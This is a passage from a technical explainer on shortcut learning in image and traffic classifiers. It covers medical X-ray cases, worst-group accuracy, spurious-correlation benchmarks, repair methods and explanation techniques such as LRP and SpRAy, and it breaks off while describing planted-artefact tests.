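Removing the markers would not have been enough to repair COVIDx, because its positive and negative images also differed in contrast and sharpness. Contrast cannot be cropped out as a marker can, because it affects the whole image, including the lungs. Zhang and colleagues took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from an unrelated hospital, changed the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Although these networks had never seen a case of COVID-19, they separated the positive from the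 negative images in COVIDx with an AUC of 0.81 using contrast and 0.84 using sharpness. On the three external collections, which medical professionals had curated, their AUCs stayed between 0.45 and 0.56.

### Shortcuts that also work at other hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues argue that even the performance a model keeps on external images may not come from recognising signs of disease. They trained networks to recognise the patient's sex, and to recognise whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or from back to front. Both skills carried over well from one dataset to the other. If men are more likely than women to test positive in both Washington and Valencia, a COVID-19 model could gain accuracy in both places by recognising men. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both datasets, and the models had responded to it in the experiment with the moved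 shoulders.

The researchers conclude from this, and from the half of performance that the models had already lost, that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of COVID-19. This is an inference, because they did not measure how much of the external score portable shortcuts explain. They showed that such shortcuts were available and that the models used at least one.

If a recogniser fails on images from another hospital, that is strong evidence that it relied on a shortcut, provided changes in the task can be ruled out. Success is weaker evidence that it did not, especially if the new hospital shares the old one's habits and patients. Clever Hans likewise succeeded with new questioners because they made the same head movement as his owner. In Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek advise having every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, so that recognising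 the hospital no longer helps.

### Beer, beans and knees

Chest X-rays contain some evidence of COVID-19, but knee X-rays should contain none of whether a patient avoids refried beans or beer. In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict both habits from knee X-rays.

The more than 25,000 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health's Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The patients had also filled in diet surveys, as Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be 'Double-Edged Sword' in Medical Research* notes, and these provided the labels. The network was ResNet18, a fairly small, ordinary convolutional network. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of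 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

These scores are well above 0.5. The researchers attribute them to the network picking up traces of where and how each X-ray was taken, rather than to luck. In a companion study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of network on the same collection and identified with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had produced an X-ray. The centres also differed considerably in their patients' demographics and outcomes.

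Suppose two centres supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 60% of patients avoid beans at one and 30% at the other. The first centre then accounts for 67% of those who avoid beans and 36% of those who don't. A model that recognised the centre perfectly and learned nothing else would have an AUC of (1 + 0.67 − 0.36)/2, or about 0.65, in predicting who avoids beans. The proportions are invented, but a difference of that size between regions of the United States seems plausible for refried beans.

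Hill and colleagues tried to remove such cues, including the centre and the machine's manufacturer. Dartmouth Health describes these attempts as only marginally successful, because the models found other patterns in the data. The models could even learn to recognise the year of an X-ray. The researchers caution that a network that can learn the year does not necessarily use it when predicting diet. The exact mixture of cues behind the 0.63 and the 0.73 therefore remains unknown.

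### Patterns that doctors cannot see

A pattern may be real even if doctors cannot see it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) list several surprising examples in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Networks have predicted age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure and major cardiac events from photographs of the retina. They have also predicted how much pain patients feel using knee X-rays, the same type of image that supposedly revealed whether patients drank beer. They can recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists are not known to be able to do, and nobody has worked out how the networks do it.

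The objection is a good one, and neither the scores nor the failed attempts to remove the cues refute it. Hill and his colleagues believe that the network switched to other shortcuts when they blocked the first ones. But we would also expect the prediction to survive such corrections if knees really did carry some trace of diet.

The two cases differ mostly in the evidence for how the information gets into the image. High blood pressure damages blood vessels, and the retina is one of the few places where a doctor can see them directly, so the condition could plausibly affect an image of the retina. There is no known way for eating refried beans to affect the appearance of a knee, but there is a well-documented indirect link, because the images reveal the clinical centre and patients differ from centre to centre.

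It is a little less clear what the network used to predict beer drinking. Drinking habits vary with sex, age and body weight, and a knee X-ray may well reflect all three. If the network used those, it would be responding to the patient's body rather than the equipment, but it still wouldn't be detecting beer drinking itself, and asking the patient would be a better way for a doctor to find out.

A plausible mechanism is only a reason to look further, and the retinal models need to pass the same checks. For example, a network could estimate blood pressure by estimating age, because blood pressure tends to rise with age. Its predictions would hold up at other clinics but add nothing for a doctor who already knew the patient's age. The evidence would be more convincing if the network could still identify which patients had high blood pressure among people of the same age and sex, photographed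 with the same camera at the same clinic. The finding should then hold at clinics with other cameras. Knee models that passed an equivalent test for beans would deserve to be taken seriously, however odd the result. Hill and colleagues ask for roughly this when they say that a discovery made with such a network needs far more proof than the correlation it found.

### Medical recognisers in 2025 and 2026

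The models in these studies are now old. DenseNet-121 dates from 2017, and many newer medical systems are foundation models, which learn from large collections of images and written reports and can be used for many tasks. Recent audits suggest that these newer models also rely on spurious correlations, though the evidence is more mixed than the headlines about beer suggest.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) also studied chest drains in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. MedCLIP is a model that learned from X-rays and medical text together. They left its image network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its internal features. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They cite an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a DenseNet-121 trained on the same public collection had an AUC of 0.940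 with drains and 0.770 without.

The smaller gap, 0.03 instead of 0.17, is shaky evidence of progress, because MedCLIP does only modestly better on X-rays without drains and much of the narrowing comes from its lower score on those with drains. The drain labels were also unreliable. Another network had supplied them for patients without pneumothorax, and three of five images that the researchers inspected contained a drain although the label said there was none. Such errors could hide part of a real gap. Another public collection included an X-ray of a skull, with labels for lung disease. The classifiers were also overconfident, so a doctor could not have relied on the probabilities they gave.

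A model can also use one disease as a shortcut to another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image editor that adds a chosen finding, such as a lung mass, to a real chest X-ray. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. The researchers then added single findings to X-rays of patients with no findings, and ran four existing models on the edited images, two of them foundation models. Every model's predictions for other findings changed too. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predictions for hernia. The foundation model Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

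The image editor may have caused some of this. When told to add fluid in the lungs, it also produced an enlarged heart in 92% of cases, and in 35% to 50% of cases when told to add the other findings. A model that then reported an enlarged heart was correct. This can't easily explain the hernias. Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited images. On an external collection from Spain, it had a higher AUC than a comparable model trained only on real images for five of the six findings, the exception being lung masses. However, each edited image had gained only one finding, and the new model developed a tendency to miss a second finding when one was already present.

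Other audits look for information that a model could misuse. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, applied 13 detection methods to the internal features of several image models and found signs of patients' sex, age and race at two institutions. On X-rays from the first institution, between six and eight of the methods detected sex. However, three of the 13 also report shortcuts in artificial data that contain none. Without those three, the count falls to between three and five out of ten. Glocker and colleagues also point out that a model can have such information in its features without using it for a diagnosis.

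An audit can also miss a shortcut. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, covered parts of medical images to test how well networks performed using the rest. For chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence that the networks could use irrelevant regions. For eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, the scores showed no sign of a shortcut, but other analyses did not rule one out.

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report them. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a September 2026 review that covers medical AI more broadly, found validation at external or multiple centres in only 5.5% of its records. Models without such validation do reach patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside*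 (2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an external test at a large academic centre, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. The failure may not have come from a shortcut, but without external validation the hospitals had little reason to expect it.

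### Encrypted network traffic

Network operators and security teams use classifiers to identify the application or malware producing network traffic. Encryption hides the contents of each data packet, so the classifiers rely heavily on what remains readable, such as addresses, packet sizes and timing. Much of this information depends on the laboratory where researchers recorded the traffic. For example, if each application connects to its own server during recording, the server's address identifies the application perfectly until the application moves to a new server.

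Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for such cues in 19 public datasets, which cover virtual private networks (VPNs), malware and encrypted applications. Their tool, BiasSeeker, begins with the data and needs no trained model. It extracts every field of every packet, turns each field X into numbers and calculates its adjusted mutual information with the label Y:

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

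Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. H is the uncertainty in a single variable. E[I] is the mutual information expected if the labels were shuffled at random. Subtracting it matters because a field with thousands of possible values will match some labels by chance. A result near 0 means no more association than chance would give, and 1 is the maximum.

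People then examine the highest-ranking fields and decide which ones should not be used to predict the label. Wang and colleagues sort these unsuitable fields into three kinds. Addresses, ports and server names can reveal the label directly. Raw timestamps and sequence numbers start from arbitrary values, which can reveal the recording session. Fields such as the TCP window size, the amount of data a computer is ready to receive, depend on the state of the network.

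Because the ranking considers one field at a time, BiasSeeker would miss a pair of fields that predict the label only in combination. Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model uses as a shortcut must have some association with the label, but the XOR task is a counterexample. Its first two inputs together predict the label perfectly, though neither is any use alone.

The window size can mislead a classifier because it changes with network conditions. Using one dataset, Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured how much each field's distribution differed between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 2.36 for the window size and 0.06 for the length of the TCP data. A classifier that had learned typical window sizes on the fast network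 would therefore receive quite different ones on the slow network.

High association does not prove use, so the researchers also hid fields from two classifiers, a simple decision tree and NetMamba, a pre-trained neural network that works on raw bytes. They did this on six datasets. Replacing addresses and ports with random values gave these accuracies for NetMamba:

| Dataset | Task | All fields | Random addresses and ports |
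|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | applications | 95% | 92% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | applications | 99% | 98% |
| ISCXVPN2016 | VPN traffic | 88% | 78% |
| SurfsharkVPN | VPN traffic | 96% | 92% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | malware | 98% | 97% |
| Ransomware | malware | 39% | 26% |

The decision tree also lost accuracy on all six, so the effect does not depend on one design. Results for other fields were less consistent. Hiding the server name did not always lower accuracy, although Wang and colleagues say it consistently does. On the Surfshark data, for example, NetMamba's accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.8% when they replaced the name with zeros. Hiding a field sometimes raised accuracy in other tests too, especially on the two malware datasets, perhaps because it removed noise that the models had been fitting.

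All these accuracies come from held-out traffic in the same datasets. They indicate how much the classifiers gained from addresses and ports on familiar data, but not how badly they would do on another network. The small losses on some datasets do not rule out shortcuts either, because a model without the addresses may get the same information from a timestamp, much as the knee models found new cues when Hill and colleagues blocked the old ones.

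Wang and colleagues do not recommend deleting every suspicious field. A server name is reasonable evidence of which application someone is using, but poor evidence of malware, because its operators can change the name to avoid detection. Even an address may be useful on an industrial network with a fixed layout.

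## Which test sets hide the error, and which expose it?

A held-out test set drawn at random from the same collection as the training data repeats the collection's coincidences in nearly the same proportions. If the hum agrees with the label in 95% of the radio archive's clips, it will agree in roughly 94% to 96% of 1,000 randomly chosen test clips. A larger test set would only bring that figure closer to 95%.

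An external test set can expose a recogniser's reliance on the hum if the other archive has different equipment, although some shortcuts go undetected, as they did in the COVID-19 models. Another approach is to use the archive's own clips but score those with only the hum or only the applause separately from the rest.

### Accuracy by group

A group is a combination of a label and a cue. Two labels and a cue that is either present or absent give four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the recogniser does worst. For a recogniser f, Ye and colleagues define it in a form equivalent to

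Acc_wg(f) = min over g of (1/n_g) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

The sum runs over the n_g test examples in group g, and 1[…] equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Replacing the minimum with the mean gives average-group accuracy, in which a group of 50 examples counts as much as a group of 500.

Suppose the recogniser gets these results on 1,000 held-out clips:

| Group | Clips | Correct | Accuracy |
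|---|---|---|---|
| Applause with hum | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| No applause, no hum | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Applause without hum | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| No applause, but hum | 0 | – | – |
| All clips | 1,000 | 941 | 94.1% |

Overall accuracy is 94.1% and worst-group accuracy is 20%. The third group barely affects overall accuracy, which would still have been 93.1% if the recogniser had missed all 50 clips in that group. The fourth group has no clips, so this test set cannot show whether the recogniser reports applause in an empty hall with a humming amplifier.

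The 20% comes from only 50 clips. Its 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from about 11% to 33%, while the interval for overall accuracy runs from 92.5% to 95.4%. A rival recogniser that got 15 of the 50 right would have an interval from 19% to 44%, so the archive could not be confident that the rival was better. Narrowing the interval to about ±5 points would take some 250 clips of applause without hum. The archive would need about 5,000 random clips to get that many, so it would do better to look for them deliberately.

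Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a recogniser is truly 80% accurate on every group and is tested on 25 clips from each, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 72% with four groups and about 65% with 16. This makes it hard to compare results from test sets with different numbers of groups.

A low score also doesn't prove that the recogniser relies on the hum. The clips without hum may come from smaller halls where the applause is fainter, and a recogniser that ignored the hum would do badly on those too.

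### The standard benchmarks

Researchers compare methods on public datasets that already have group labels. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues set up three that are still widely used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Two of them, Waterbirds and CelebA, are the bird and celebrity pictures from the experiments on model size. The researchers made Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show water birds on land. In CelebA, 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The third, MultiNLI, contains the sentence pairs in which "never" goes with contradiction, and its cue is whether a negation word is present.

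*WILDS* (2020) describes CivilComments-WILDS, a set of 450,000 online comments that crowdworkers labelled for toxicity and for the demographic identities mentioned. Pairing each of eight identities with each label (toxic or non-toxic) gives 16 groups. Scoring by identity alone would be a weaker test, because a recogniser that called every comment about one religion harmless could score well if most of those comments were harmless. The groups overlap because a comment can mention more than one identity.

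Ordinary training gives a large gap on all four:

| Benchmark | Label | Cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | relation between sentences | negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments-WILDS | toxicity | identity mentioned | 92.2% | 56.0% |

The first three rows are Sagawa and colleagues' results. The last is an earlier baseline that *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) quotes for comparison.

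Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked whether such datasets agree about which methods work. Often they don't. In results that another team had published, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of images with varied contexts. Bell and colleagues suspected that some datasets were hard for reasons unrelated to the cue, so they trained each model twice, once normally and once with every example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. They then compared the two versions on the worst group:

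K = log [P(labels | inputs, reweighted model) / P(labels | inputs, ordinary model)]

The numerator and denominator are the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels. A high K means that discouraging the model from using the cue helps a great deal, so the cue was probably causing the errors. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where poor scores must have another main cause. ImageNetBG, another of the datasets, hardly had a worst group, because the standard deviation of accuracy across its groups was 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds.

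Bell and colleagues recommend finding the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own task, then choosing the method that does best on it. This is sensible, but calculating K requires labels for the cue, and errors in those labels make K less reliable.

A good benchmark score also covers only the cue that the benchmark's makers chose to test. With k yes-or-no cues and two labels there are 2^(k+1) groups, and the most informative ones quickly become tiny as k grows. If three independent cues each conflict with the label in 5% of clips, all three conflict in only one clip in 8,000. Testing one cue at a time can mislead, because a model repaired to rely less on one cue may rely more on another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, cites experiments in which this happened.

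A test set can also hide errors within a single group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the smallest groups, for instance by altering the mix of bird species in Waterbirds. On the original CelebA test, one method slightly outperformed the paper's own, but it lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy on the altered version.

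### Inferring groups without labels

Most real datasets don't record which examples contain the cue. For text, a short program can check every example for a suspected word, but nobody can write such a check for a cue they haven't thought of. Some methods therefore try to work out the groups from how a trained model behaves.

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first, weaker model, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight when training a second model. If the first model made the errors in the table above on 1,000 training clips, the list would contain 59 clips, 40 of them applause without hum. The list would include 80% of the clips that contradict the cue, without anyone having to identify the hum first.

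The list is only this useful if the first model makes suitable errors. A fully trained large network usually fits every training example, so there are no errors to list. Mislabelled clips also end up on the list, and giving them extra weight teaches the second model the labellers' mistakes.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses a fully trained network instead and flags examples by how sensitive the network is to perturbations. On Waterbirds, it flagged about twice as many pictures as the minority groups contained, yet retraining with the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The paper's explanation is that extra weight on an ordinary picture does little harm, so finding the rare pictures matters more than avoiding false flags. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single run on one dataset, with no comparison against other methods under matched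 conditions.

Other methods look for clusters, on the assumption that examples with the same cue tend to lie close together in a model's internal features. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) also uses this idea. But a clustering algorithm always returns some grouping, so the user still has to decide whether a cluster corresponds to a spurious cue, a real subtype of the event, or nothing of interest.

Many methods that infer groups for training still need true group labels to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists JTT and three other methods among these, and only two dedicated methods, GEORGE and ExMap, that need no group labels. When no group labels are available, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) selects models by their accuracy on the worst class. In the 1,000-clip example, the worst class is the 500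 clips with applause, and its 90.2% accuracy gives only a faint warning of the 20% accuracy on the 50 conflicting clips. If those 50 clips were split evenly between applause with no hum and hum with no applause, and accuracy on them stayed at 20%, both classes would score 94.1% and there would be no warning.

### Delzer and Bender's comparison of repairs

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens when examples that contradict the cue are very scarce. They used five image datasets:

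| Dataset | Label | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | blond or not | gender |
| Camelyon17 | breast cancer metastasis or healthy tissue | colour cast of two hospitals' images |
| Follicles | early or growing ovarian follicle | size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles had two versions of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing settings). In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, it matched in 98% of images in one class and was evenly split in the other. Each minority group therefore had eight training images and two validation images. The test sets were much larger, and most had equal numbers from every group. Follicles was used unchanged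 because it has only 1,507 images.

Networks given ordinary training did very well on validation data. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly but only 55.3% of the balanced test images, and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%. A hospital that checked only the validation accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the colour cast.

Delzer and Bender then applied five methods to the same flawed networks. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers. The assumption is that the earlier layers have already learned the real signal and the last one gives the cue too much weight, so retraining it on equal numbers of examples from each group should correct the weights.

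Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) can change the whole network. It minimises the highest average loss of any group, in practice by giving a group more weight while its loss is high. It fails when the network can memorise the rare examples. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% both with and without Group DRO when the networks fitted nearly all the training data. When they stopped training early, they got 88.3% with Group DRO and 25.0% without it.

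Two further methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes the component along that direction from every image's features, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), edits an image until the network's answer changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This creates new examples for the groups that have too few, without requiring group labels.

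With true group labels for the other four methods, average-group accuracy on the test sets was as follows, in per cent:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
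| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

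CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. In worst-group accuracy, it came first on only four, and RR-ClArC on three. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher, a second network standing in for a human expert, was trained on data with equal numbers from every group and so did not share the bias. The other methods had only labels for the few images they were given. Bender was also first author on the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by another group would carry more weight.

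DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage. The recommended practice is to retrain on images that the network has not yet learned from, but none could be spared. On every dataset except Follicles, DFR had 32 images, eight from each group, and the network had usually memorised them all. The loss was already close to zero, so retraining changed little. On Follicles, DFR had 93 images per group, the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly before retraining, and average-group accuracy rose by ten points. DFR's low mean mostly reflects this shortage and is weak evidence of how last-layer retraining performs with enough data.

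### When the group labels are also uncertain

Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with groups inferred by Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which maps how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer and clusters images with similar maps. SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, it assigned 30 images to a minority group that really had 10 members, and only 20% of those 30 had the right cue label. On CelebA Blond, they could not get usable groups.

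SpRAy sometimes found a cue other than the known one. A few Camelyon17 images, all in the healthy class, had a black bar across them, and the clusters matched the bar instead of the colour cast. On CelebA Blond, the clusters often matched background colour. These cues may be real shortcuts too, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for them and could not check. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew most clusters by hand, already knowing which cue they were looking for. Someone auditing an unfamiliar dataset would not know this.

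### Choosing a model with two examples per group

The scarcity of minority images caused the most harm when Delzer and Bender chose between versions of a corrected network. For every correction method except CFKD, they kept the version with the highest average-group accuracy on the validation images. In the symmetric datasets, each minority group had two validation images and each majority group had 98. One more correct answer in a minority group therefore raises the average over the four groups by 12.5 points, compared with about 0.26 points for one more in a majority group.

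Luck matters when a minority group has only two validation images. Suppose a dataset has one such group, and a poor model classifies 20% of the group's images correctly. The model has a 4% chance of getting both validation images right, so a search through 100 equally poor and independent models would turn up about four with a perfect score on that group. A good model that is right 80% of the time has a 36% chance of missing at least one of the two. Real candidates resemble one another, so their errors are not independent, but a large search still offers many chances for a lucky result.

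This problem appeared repeatedly in the experiments. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when the correction was applied at the network's first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On Follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6% on the test images, while a version that differed only in how it estimated the cue's direction would have scored 81.1%. RR-ClArC scored 79.6% on symmetric Squares with the true group labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical.

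Gaps of a few points in the results table are therefore not a sound basis for choosing between methods. The much larger gaps on Squares and CelebA Smiling are harder to attribute to luck, though Delzer and Bender corrected only one starting network per dataset, always of the same design and with one intended cue. Group DRO had only one setting to tune, which left fewer chances to pick a lucky version and probably helped make its results more consistent. Moving more minority images into the validation set would make the choice of version more reliable, but it would leave fewer of a group's ten images for training.

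## Can explanations of a model's decisions reveal a cue that nobody suspected?

Measuring accuracy by group works only for a cue that someone has already thought of. Explanation methods might reveal other cues, because they estimate which parts of an input, or which training examples, drove a model's decision. Most are "post hoc", meaning they are applied to a model that has already been trained.

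### Attribution by gradient and by masking

Attribution methods score each part of an input by its effect on the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. The two-cue recogniser for applause shows how the main methods differ. Its output is 2.20s + 2.94c, where s is +1 if the clip contains clapping and −1 if it doesn't, and c is +1 or −1 in the same way for the hum. For a clip with clapping but no hum, the output is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the recogniser wrongly reports no applause.

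A gradient method measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. The gradient is 2.20 for the clapping and 2.94 for the hum in every clip. Masking replaces one part of the input with a neutral value and records how the output changes. Setting the hum input c to 0 raises the score from −0.74 to 2.20, so the missing hum caused the error. A decomposition divides the score into contributions that add up to it, here +2.20 from the clapping and −2.94 from the missing hum.

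Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces such a decomposition for a neural network. It starts with the output and works backwards. Each neuron j passes its relevance R_j to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

The process ends at the pixels, whose scores add up to the output.

In a real network the gradient varies from one input to the next and can be noisy. SmoothGrad averages it over many copies of the input with added noise. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from a baseline x₀, often a black image, to the actual image x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

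(x − x₀) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα

Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

These methods can disagree about the same model. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared LRP with gradients on networks that played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to knock down a wall. The networks learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall. The tunnel gained relevance in the LRP maps as training went on, but it had none in the gradient maps, so someone with only the gradient maps would have missed this strategy. The gradient maps also highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball, apparently because moving the ball there would have changed the prediction most.

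### Concepts and training examples

A heatmap shows where a model found something but not what it found. Concept activation methods start from a concept that the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. In the best-known one, TCAV, the user collects images with the tag and images without it. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by the network's internal features h, and its weights form a vector v that points towards "tag". The sensitivity of class k to the tag is

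∇_h f_k(h) · v

where f_k is the network's score for that class. A positive value means that moving the features towards "tag" raises the score.

The user has to think of the tag first, which is a serious drawback when looking for an unsuspected cue. The linear classifier is also learned, so it can rely on spurious cues too. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that such classifiers often detect a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely occur alongside it. If the tagged images all came from one X-ray machine, v might point towards that machine's contrast.

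Other methods rank the training examples. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test example x_t would change if a training example x_i had counted for slightly more:

I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

The gradients here are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A method that needs less compute takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is high, a training step that helps with one example also helps with the other.

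Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, add a heatmap showing which region of a training image made it influential. They trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these errors, a standard heatmap of the test picture highlighted the sheep, since there was no square. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

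This is a promising way to investigate an error, but it needs an error to start from. In an ordinary held-out set, the sheep would have had red squares too, so the network would have made few such mistakes.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

In the best-known case of heatmaps revealing an unsuspected cue, a classifier was using a source tag to recognise horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design based on statistics of small image patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both classifiers recognised horses well. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag giving their source. Nobody had noticed that the tag was distinctive of horse pictures. Cutting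 it out greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" response, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

Looking through thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow, so the researchers developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups them in four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size and shape.
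3. Apply spectral clustering, which groups the heatmaps by similarity using the eigenvalues of a matrix.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated clusters, and have a person inspect them.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy separated four strategies for recognising horses. One used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures. But the researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again was only a check on the method.

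The neural network provided a better test. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the picture's edge. In pictures of aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this cue. SpRAy put the padded aeroplane images in a separate cluster, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

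An explanation can therefore reveal a cue that nobody suspected. But these examples are all successes, so they don't show how many cues the method missed. A person also has to recognise what the members of a cluster have in common. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy on much smaller datasets, they had to draw most of the clusters by hand, already knowing the cue. SpRAy remains in use. The 2026 review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes it alongside Class Artifact Compensation, the family of corrections that includes P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.

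### Planted artefacts and the cues that explanations miss

To count how often explanations miss a cue, researchers need models that rely on a cue they know about but the person using the explanation does not. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds.

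They first confirmed that each model really used its artefact. For an artefact planted in class j, they took images that had no artefact and that the model assigned to some other class, and calculated

spurious score = P(model answers j once the artefact is added)

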